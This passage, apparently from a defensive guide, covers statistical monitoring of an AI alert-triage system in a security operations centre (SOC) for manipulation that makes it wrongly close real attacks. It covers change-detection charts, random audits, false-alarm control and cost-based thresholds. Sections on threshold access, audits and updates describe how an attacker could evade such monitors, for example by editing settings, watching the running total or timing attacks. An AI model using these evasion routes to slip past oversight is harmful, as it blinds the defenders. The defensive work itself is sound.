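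At the same false-alarm rate, combining the CUSUM with the Shewhart and chi-squared tests cut the average detection delay for the smallest injected errors from 48 time steps to 39. The combination also missed fewer intermittent attacks when the thresholds were high enough to make false alarms rare. The Shewhart test did best against intermittent attacks, and the chi-squared test did best against very small, lasting ones. For larger, steady attacks, the CUSUM alone did slightly better, because the two extra tests account for some of the allowed false alarms.

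A SOC should expect a smaller gain. The simulated grid produced 115 measurements at every time step, whereas a chart of daily closures has one number a day, so a window of 80 readings would cover nearly three months. The combination is still subject to the limit that Ramtin and colleagues found, because the best possible monitor for a small, steady change is already a CUSUM built for it. The combination helps detect changes that a CUSUM built for a different kind of change would miss.

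### Who can see and edit the thresholds

An attacker who can edit the monitor's settings can hide a change of any size by raising the threshold or resetting the baseline. Only a few people should have permission to do either, and the team should log and review every edit. The monitored AI system, and any account it uses, should have no write access to the settings.

Limiting who can read the settings is a weaker defence. Kloft and Laskov follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the method secret. They point out that an attacker who observes the same traffic as a detector can often reconstruct what it has learned. An attacker could also guess that a SOC uses a standard CUSUM and tolerates about one false alarm a year. The team should choose thresholds that would still be acceptable if an attacker knew them.

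Keeping the running total's current value secret matters more than keeping the settings secret. The covert-change theorems cover an attacker who chooses one size of change and keeps to it. An attacker who could read the total each day could adjust the change in response, and might hide more than the theorems allow. Kurt and colleagues consider this impractical in a power grid, because the attacker would have to monitor every meter continuously. In a SOC, the total may be on a dashboard that every analyst can open. Restricting access to the dashboard takes little effort, but there appears to be no published test of how much it helps.

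### Audits that nobody can predict

Random audits complement the chart because an attacker can't avoid them by spreading wrong closures over a longer period. If analysts re-check 50 of the 1,600 daily closures, each wrong closure has a one in 32 chance of being in the sample. On average, the system makes 32 wrong closures before the audit draws one, whether they happen in a week or over a year. At 1.3 a day, that takes about 24 days, compared with 169 days and 224 wrong closures for the chart. If reviewers miss 17% of the attacks they see, as the analysts who saw no AI verdict did in Bono's trial, the system makes about 39 wrong closures on average before the audit catches one.

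Auditing a sample of closures works only if nobody can tell in advance which ones the team will check. An audit every Monday of the previous Friday's alerts leaves the other days unchecked, and a sample drawn before the AI has made its decisions could leak to someone with access to the queue. The team should draw the sample after closure and at irregular times. An occasional unannounced day with 200 audits instead of 50 would also make it harder for an attacker to plan around the usual number.

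Researchers have tested two of these defences, frozen reference periods and combinations of monitors, but only in simulations and on data from other fields. The figure of 32 wrong closures follows from random sampling, so it holds whatever the attacker's timing. But it depends on reviewers recognising an attack deliberately made to look harmless, and the grid simulations and covert-change theorems do not show whether reviewers can do this.

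## How many false alarms a team can afford

A team can shorten any of the chart delays calculated so far by lowering the threshold, but the chart will then give more false alarms. Critics of rate monitoring think that a chart sensitive enough to catch a careful attacker would raise so many alarms that analysts would stop checking them. Supporters answer that statistical corrections can limit the number of false alarms, and that a false alarm is acceptable if checking it takes minutes.

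### Why most warnings are false

The critics' argument predates AI triage. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, including 20 produced by two intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and only one in every 100,000 harmless records, just 66% of its alarms would be real, because there are so many harmless records. With one wrong flag per 1,000 harmless records, that share would drop to about 2%. Missing some intrusion records lowers the share much less. If the first detector caught only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

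Bayes' theorem gives the same calculation for a closure chart:

share of warnings that are real = (m × d) / (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of days on which someone is manipulating the system, d is the chance of a warning on such a day, and f is the chance of a warning on a normal day. Suppose m is one in 1,000, such as a four-day attack every 11 years. A Shewhart chart that detects only rises and gives one false alarm a year has an f of 1/365. If the attack adds 50 closures a day, d is about 50%, and 15% of warnings are real. If it adds five a day, d is 0.6%, and about one warning in 440 is real.

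Lowering the limit from 2.8 standard deviations to 2 raises the chance of catching the larger attack on a given day from 50% to 79%. But false alarms rise to about eight a year, and only 3% of warnings are then real. With the original limit, a day without a warning raises the probability that nobody is manipulating the system only from 99.9% to 99.95%.

Hospitals have the same problem with false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and gave no alert in 87.6% of the stays without sepsis, but only 14.5% of its alerts were correct.

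It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on research from power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. On that basis, analysts might ignore a chart whose warnings are real 15% of the time, even if it gives only one or two a year. That seems too pessimistic for such a rare warning, but it is a fair worry about one that arrives every week. Attackers can also benefit when people get used to false alarms. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards expect them.

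### Two hundred charts at once

The calculation so far covers one chart. If the example SOC also charts each of its 200 detection rules every day, with an upper limit at three standard deviations, each chart has a 0.135% chance of a false alarm per day. Together, the 200 charts give about 0.27 false alarms a day, or 99 a year. To reduce the total to one a year, each chart can give a false alarm only once in 73,000 checks, which requires a limit of about 4.2 standard deviations.

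Every chart takes longer to detect a change with the higher limit. If a rule's daily closures rise by three standard deviations, a chart detects the change after two days on average with the lower limit and after about 8.5 days with the higher one.

These figures assume normally distributed counts, but counts for a single rule are too small for that assumption to hold. If a rule averages eight closures a day and they occur independently, the chance of a count more than three standard deviations above the average is 0.37%, nearly three times the normal figure. The 200 charts would then give about 0.74 false alarms a day. The team should calculate exact limits for small counts. In this example, a rate of about one false alarm a year across all 200 charts requires a limit of 22 closures, the same as the daily closure cap in the earlier example.

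The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of any false alarm in a round of tests by the number of tests. This guarantees that the actual chance stays within the permitted level, even if the tests are related, as they are when one software update affects many rules. But when tests are related, the correction requires more evidence than necessary, and it always makes changes in a single rule harder to detect.

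### Controlling the share of false warnings

A team may care more about how many of its warnings are false than about whether any are. The false discovery rate is the average share of false warnings among all warnings, counting a round without warnings as zero. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which starts from each rule's p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed. For 200 rules and a target of 10%, it works like this:

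1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.0005 (10% divided by 200), the second smallest with 0.001, the third with 0.0015, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and flag that rule and all those before it.

Suppose a faulty model update changes ten rules, with p-values from 0.0001 to 0.0049. The tenth p-value is just below its limit of 0.005, so the procedure flags all ten rules. A Bonferroni correction with the same 10% compares every p-value with 0.0005 and might flag only two or three. The procedure is therefore more likely to flag a moderately unusual rule when other rules are also unusual, which is useful when one cause affects many rules.

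On a day when nothing has changed, however, every warning is false. If the tests are independent, a 10% target allows at least one false warning on 10% of such days, or about 36 days a year. The target would need to be about 0.27% to meet the example's tolerance of one a year.

Daily testing also makes the false discovery rate harder to control. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that if a monitor has a finite average time to a false alarm, its worst-case false discovery rate is 100%. If nothing changes, someone who waits for the first warning will eventually get one, and it will be false. They propose limiting the ratio of the error rate to the expected length of monitoring instead. If that ratio is at most 1/365 per day, the false discovery rate is at most about 8% for monitoring that lasts 30 days on average, and the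 average time to a false alarm is at least a year. One of their procedures applies a version of Benjamini–Hochberg to evidence that builds up over time.

Other methods keep the false discovery rate low by becoming stricter the longer they run. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection (2026)*, a review of methods for monitoring many data streams, this can greatly delay detection of changes that happen late. For a SOC that expects to run its monitor for years, limiting the average number of false alarms is probably more practical. The share of alarms that are false is still worth tracking, because it affects whether analysts trust the next alarm.

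### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary statistical test is designed to be run once. A team that repeats it after every new alert and stops at the first significant result has many more chances of getting a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this for AI models that grade the output of other AI systems. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated on a moving window of data, gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

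Anytime-valid tests keep their guarantee however often the team checks the results. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In the earlier example of known-answer alerts, the SOC inserts ten fresh simulated attacks a day and the AI system normally closes one in ten. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the system now closes half of them. Each closed attack multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each escalated attack multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 1, so the bet makes no profit on average.

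By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 in a betting game with no average profit has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. *When Your Model Stops Working (2026)* uses the same rule to monitor whether a model's stated probabilities remain accurate. If the system starts closing half the test attacks on the first day, the stake reaches 20 after about seven tests.

A change that comes later takes longer to detect. After 100 tests with normal results, the stake has shrunk to almost nothing and would need about 80 more tests, or eight days, to reach 20. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting new bets as the data arrives and combining them. In one version, the stake never starts a new round below 1, just as a CUSUM never falls below zero. Unlike the single bet, this chart will eventually give a false alarm, but with a threshold of 3,650, the average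 time to one is at least 3,650 tests, or a year. At that threshold, the chart detects the change after about 17 tests.

| Method | What it limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false alarm in one round of tests | Each test is correct on its own |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Average share of false warnings in one round | Tests are independent or related in certain ways |
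| Single running bet | Chance of ever giving a false alarm | The bet makes no average profit while nothing changes |
| E-detector | How often false alarms occur on average | The same, for every new bet |
| Conformal test martingale | Chance of ever giving a false alarm | The order of past and new data carries no information |

A conformal test martingale needs no formula for normal behaviour. It scores how strange each new case is, ranks the score among earlier ones, and keeps a running bet that the ranks are not evenly spread. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard version also reacts to harmless changes. If a hospital's patients become slightly younger, for example, the martingale may give a warning even if the model works as well as before. The paper's version adjusts to mild changes in the inputs and gives a warning for severe ones. It also gives a warning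 when the same inputs begin to lead to different outcomes, but it needs correct answers to detect this.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tests directly whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount. A SOC could run this test on its audit results, and a new mail program that changes the closure rate but causes no extra mistakes would not count as harmful. But audits establish the correct answer for only a few alerts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of true answers with a larger number generated by another model. In triage, a second AI could judge every closure, and the audits could correct for its mistakes.

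### When the guarantee fails

These guarantees depend on the assumptions in the table, which real data may violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) used a conformal test martingale to decide when to adjust forecasting models as they ran. If the assumptions had held, about seven of the 135 runs on real data would have given a false alarm, but all 135 gave warnings. Replacing the martingale with e-detectors made no difference.

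Some of those warnings may have been correct, because the real data may have contained genuine changes. But the complete system also gave warnings in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. When the researchers fed the same monitor independent random scores, it gave a warning in at most one of 60 runs, so the code evidently worked. The scores from the running system did not behave as the theory requires. Successive scores were related, and the monitor was changing the model that produced them. Han and Qu don't establish which part of this loop caused the false warnings.

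Triage data has similar problems. Closure rates follow a weekly pattern, alerts arrive in clusters, and agents like Elastic's read the outcomes of past cases, so one decision can affect the next. E-detectors don't require independent data, but they require a correct limit on what is normal given all the earlier data. A baseline closure rate of 80% every day fails that requirement if the normal weekend rate is 85%. Before relying on a published guarantee, a SOC should run the monitor on several quiet months of its own records and count the warnings.

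### Five drift detectors on data without drift

Monitoring software often has default thresholds that nobody has checked in this way. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors on a public dataset of people's incomes. Each of the 30 simulated days used a random sample of the reference data, so every warning was false. Singh repeated the experiment with five random seeds and several sample sizes.

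The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit models, did worst. It sorts values into ranges and compares the share in each range with the reference share. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions at the point where they differ most, gave almost no false alarms.

| Records in each daily sample | PSI, days with a false alarm | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, days with a false alarm |
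|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The usual PSI threshold of 0.2 does not depend on sample size. With ten ranges, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of records, which is 0.18 for 50 records, almost at the threshold, and 0.045 for 200. A typical rule in the example SOC produces ten alerts a day, so collecting 200 would take 20 days.

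The Kolmogorov–Smirnov false alarm counts look too low, since a single daily test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and the data had 14 features to test. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are identical with and without it. The contrast between small and large samples for the PSI is more convincing than the exact ranking of the detectors.

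A detector that raises few false alarms can still be a poor choice. Maximum mean discrepancy, another of the five, raised almost none but missed nearly all the drift that Singh later added. The experiment used only one dataset and monitored the model's inputs, such as age, rather than its decisions. It shows that a default threshold can fail badly on small samples, but it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate for a closure chart.

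### Real changes with harmless causes

No threshold can prevent warnings about real but harmless changes. The closure rate really does change when a company installs new software, an engineer tunes a detection rule, the vendor updates the model, or half the staff go on holiday. These warnings are not false alarms in the statistical sense, but an analyst still has to look into them. If the SOC gets 12 such warnings and one statistical false alarm a year, and detects one manipulation every ten years, only about one warning in 131 comes from manipulation.

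A widely used model made by the software company Epic warned hospital staff about patients who might have sepsis. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports alert counts from Michigan and three other health systems.

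| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Nobody had attacked the model, and nothing in the study suggests that its software had changed. If the number of patients had stayed the same, 1,363 alerts would have been a rate of 13%, so much of the rise came from the smaller number of patients. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, which was a burden on nurses. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right or wrong. A warning from a chart of the alert rate would have been justified, but it wouldn't have shown which they were.

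The team can often identify a harmless cause by comparing the warning with a log of planned changes. A planned change has to match the size and location of the shift in closures or downgrades, as well as its date. If an engineer tuned one rule on Monday, a rise in closures under 30 rules needs another explanation. Replaying a fixed set of alerts can also show whether the triage model has changed. If the SOC uses a second AI to review closures, that model needs its own fixed set, because an update to the reviewer can look like a decline in the triage system. Li's method, which uses human-labelled examples for this purpose, correctly identified the grading model as the cause in all 60 runs after a version change and in 110 of 120 runs after a change to its instructions.

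A better choice of statistic can also prevent some alarms caused by harmless changes. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) monitors models that predict which homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, but the link between the model's scores and early repayment may stay the same. Xu's test therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and checks whether the model still predicts which loans are repaid early. The test's chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%. On loan data from 2016 to 2025, a separate test of the overall level gave warnings for both versions of the model, while Xu's test gave none. Another rule, which looks for changes in either direction, found that the link had weakened for one version and strengthened for the other.

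A triage version would compare the kinds of alerts the system closed today with the kinds it usually closes, regardless of how many it closed. It would miss manipulation that affects all kinds of alerts equally, so it would have to run alongside a chart of total closures.

During a planned update, it is safer for a team to expect a particular change in the affected rules, leave the other charts running and audit more closures until the update has settled. If the team switched off the monitor instead, an intruder who knew the schedule could use that period, though this is conjecture.

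### Setting the threshold by cost

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for intrusion alarms. Acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring signals makes the detection system useless. Canale's alert budget limits only the false positives, whereas a cost rule also takes into account what a slower warning would cost:

yearly cost = false alarms a year × cost of an investigation + manipulations a year × loss per day × detection delay

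This example is arithmetic, not an industry standard. Suppose an investigation costs $2,000, undetected manipulation costs $20,000 a day, and an attack happens once every ten years. All three figures are invented. The attack adds 18 closures a day, and the SOC uses a CUSUM tuned to that rise. The standard deviation is the original 18.

| False alarms a year | Average delay | Investigations | Expected loss | Total |
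|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.0 days | $200 | $26,100 | $26,300 |
| 1 | 8.5 days | $2,000 | $17,000 | $19,000 |
| 2 | 7.2 days | $4,000 | $14,300 | $18,300 |
| 4 | 5.9 days | $8,000 | $11,800 | $19,800 |
| 12 | 4.0 days | $24,000 | $8,000 | $32,000 |

The cost is lowest at two false alarms a year, but any rate between one and four costs within 8% of that minimum. The example's tolerance of one a year is therefore reasonable under these assumptions.

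Each additional false alarm saves less time than the one before. With Lorden's formula for the delay, the cheapest number is roughly:

false alarms a year ≈ (manipulations a year × loss per day) / (cost of an investigation × D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the last section, which is 0.5 for a rise of one standard deviation. The example gives (0.1 × 20,000)/(2,000 × 0.5), or 2.

The weakest input is the frequency of manipulation, because there are no reliable figures for AI triage. The rule would give 20 false alarms a year if attacks happened every year, but only one every five years if they happened once a century. The team should try several values and record which one it chose. A more sensitive chart also reacts to more harmless changes, which gives the team more alarms to investigate.

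The rule does not work for small attacks. For an attack that adds five closures a day, following it would mean accepting about 26 false alarms a year, or one every two weeks. A chart that gives false alarms that often can hardly distinguish such a small rise from chance, as the covert-change theorems predict, so the money would be better spent on audits.

### Starting with a cheap response

A short first check can make many of the $2,000 investigations unnecessary. Suppose an analyst first spends an hour, at a cost of $200, checking the change log and reading a few of the affected alerts. If one false alarm in ten still needs a full investigation, the average cost of a false alarm falls to $400. The recommended number of false alarms under the rule then rises from two a year to ten. The average delay drops from 7.2 days to 4.3, and the total yearly cost drops from $18,300 to about $12,600.

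The gain in speed depends on analysts recognising real manipulation at first look. If they dismiss it and restart the chart, the system keeps wrongly closing alerts until the next warning. In the example, the gain disappears if analysts dismiss 40% of the warnings caused by real attacks. That could happen if they have seen hundreds of false alarms and expect another.

A team can therefore set several thresholds and save the more disruptive responses for stronger evidence. In the example, it might take a first look when the CUSUM passes 35 closures, which happens by chance about ten times a year. It might consider suspending automatic closures when the CUSUM passes 73, which happens by chance about once a year. The CUSUM continues to rise during the first look, so investigating early doesn't delay the later warning.

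The table gives the extra work for a rule with eight automatic closures a day and for the whole example system, assuming ten minutes for each alert.

| Response | One rule | All rules |
|---|---|---|
| Audit half of new closures | 40 minutes a day | 133 hours a day |
| Suspend automatic closure | 80 minutes a day | 267 hours a day |
| Reopen two weeks of closures | 19 hours once | 3,733 hours once |

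The first look should therefore try to narrow the warning down to a rule, machine or source. Suspending automatic closures for one typical rule adds 2% to the analysts' usual 400 alerts a day. Suspending all automatic closures would give them 2,000 alerts a day and require more than 30 additional people. In practice, the queue would grow, analysts would rush, and they might miss the attack that caused the warning.

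If the first look is inconclusive, the team can enlarge the audit. Li gives a formula for doing this gradually:

share to check = normal share + (1 − normal share) × evidence / threshold

The audit rate rises with the evidence, which is the current stake in an anytime-valid test. The example SOC normally audits 50 of 1,600 closures, or about 3%, so it checks one closure every four days under the typical rule. When the stake is halfway to the threshold, it checks about four a day. The test stays valid because the audit rate depends only on past evidence. In Li's experiments, auditing this way cost 21–28% as much as checking everything with the more expensive grading model. It detected drift more slowly than a larger fixed sample, and on the faintest drift it did no better than a fixed sample of the same cost.

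### Suspending closures and reopening old ones

Suspending automatic closure for a rule stops further harm while the team investigates. It also gives analysts more alerts to review, so the team should decide in advance how many rules it can suspend at once. Pausing the sepsis model at Michigan had the opposite effect, giving nurses fewer alerts. An intruder might also try to trigger suspensions to overload the analysts with harmless alerts, although there appears to be no reported case. Each suspension should have an owner and a review date.

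Software can suspend a rule automatically, but Han and Qu found that automatic responses can do more damage than the change they address. Repeated warnings kept their monitor's response active during a brief disturbance in the weather data. This raised one forecasting model's final error from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1, and made the other two models' forecasts fail completely. Suspending one rule is safer because people can still decide its alerts and the team can easily reverse the suspension. Automatically retraining the model or resetting the baseline is riskier because the manipulation could become part of what counts as normal behaviour.

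Even a suspension can set off further warnings. If the team stops the AI from closing alerts under a rule that normally has 100 closures a day, the total drops by more than five standard deviations, and the chart gives a warning. The team should remove suspended rules from both the count and the baseline until they return to normal.

Naveed and colleagues found that existing monitoring tools largely automate the detection of problems, but people still do much of the investigation and response. A SOC that budgets only for the software will probably find that its analysts have no time to handle the warnings.

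Reopening past closures takes the most work, so it makes sense to wait until an audit has confirmed a wrong closure or the team has found planted text. The team can start from the date when the CUSUM estimates the change began, but should also check some earlier closures because that estimate is rough. If the wrong closures have a phrase, sender or machine in common, searching for it may find the others in minutes. Analysts can then review the remaining closures under the rule in order of risk, with the AI's verdicts hidden.
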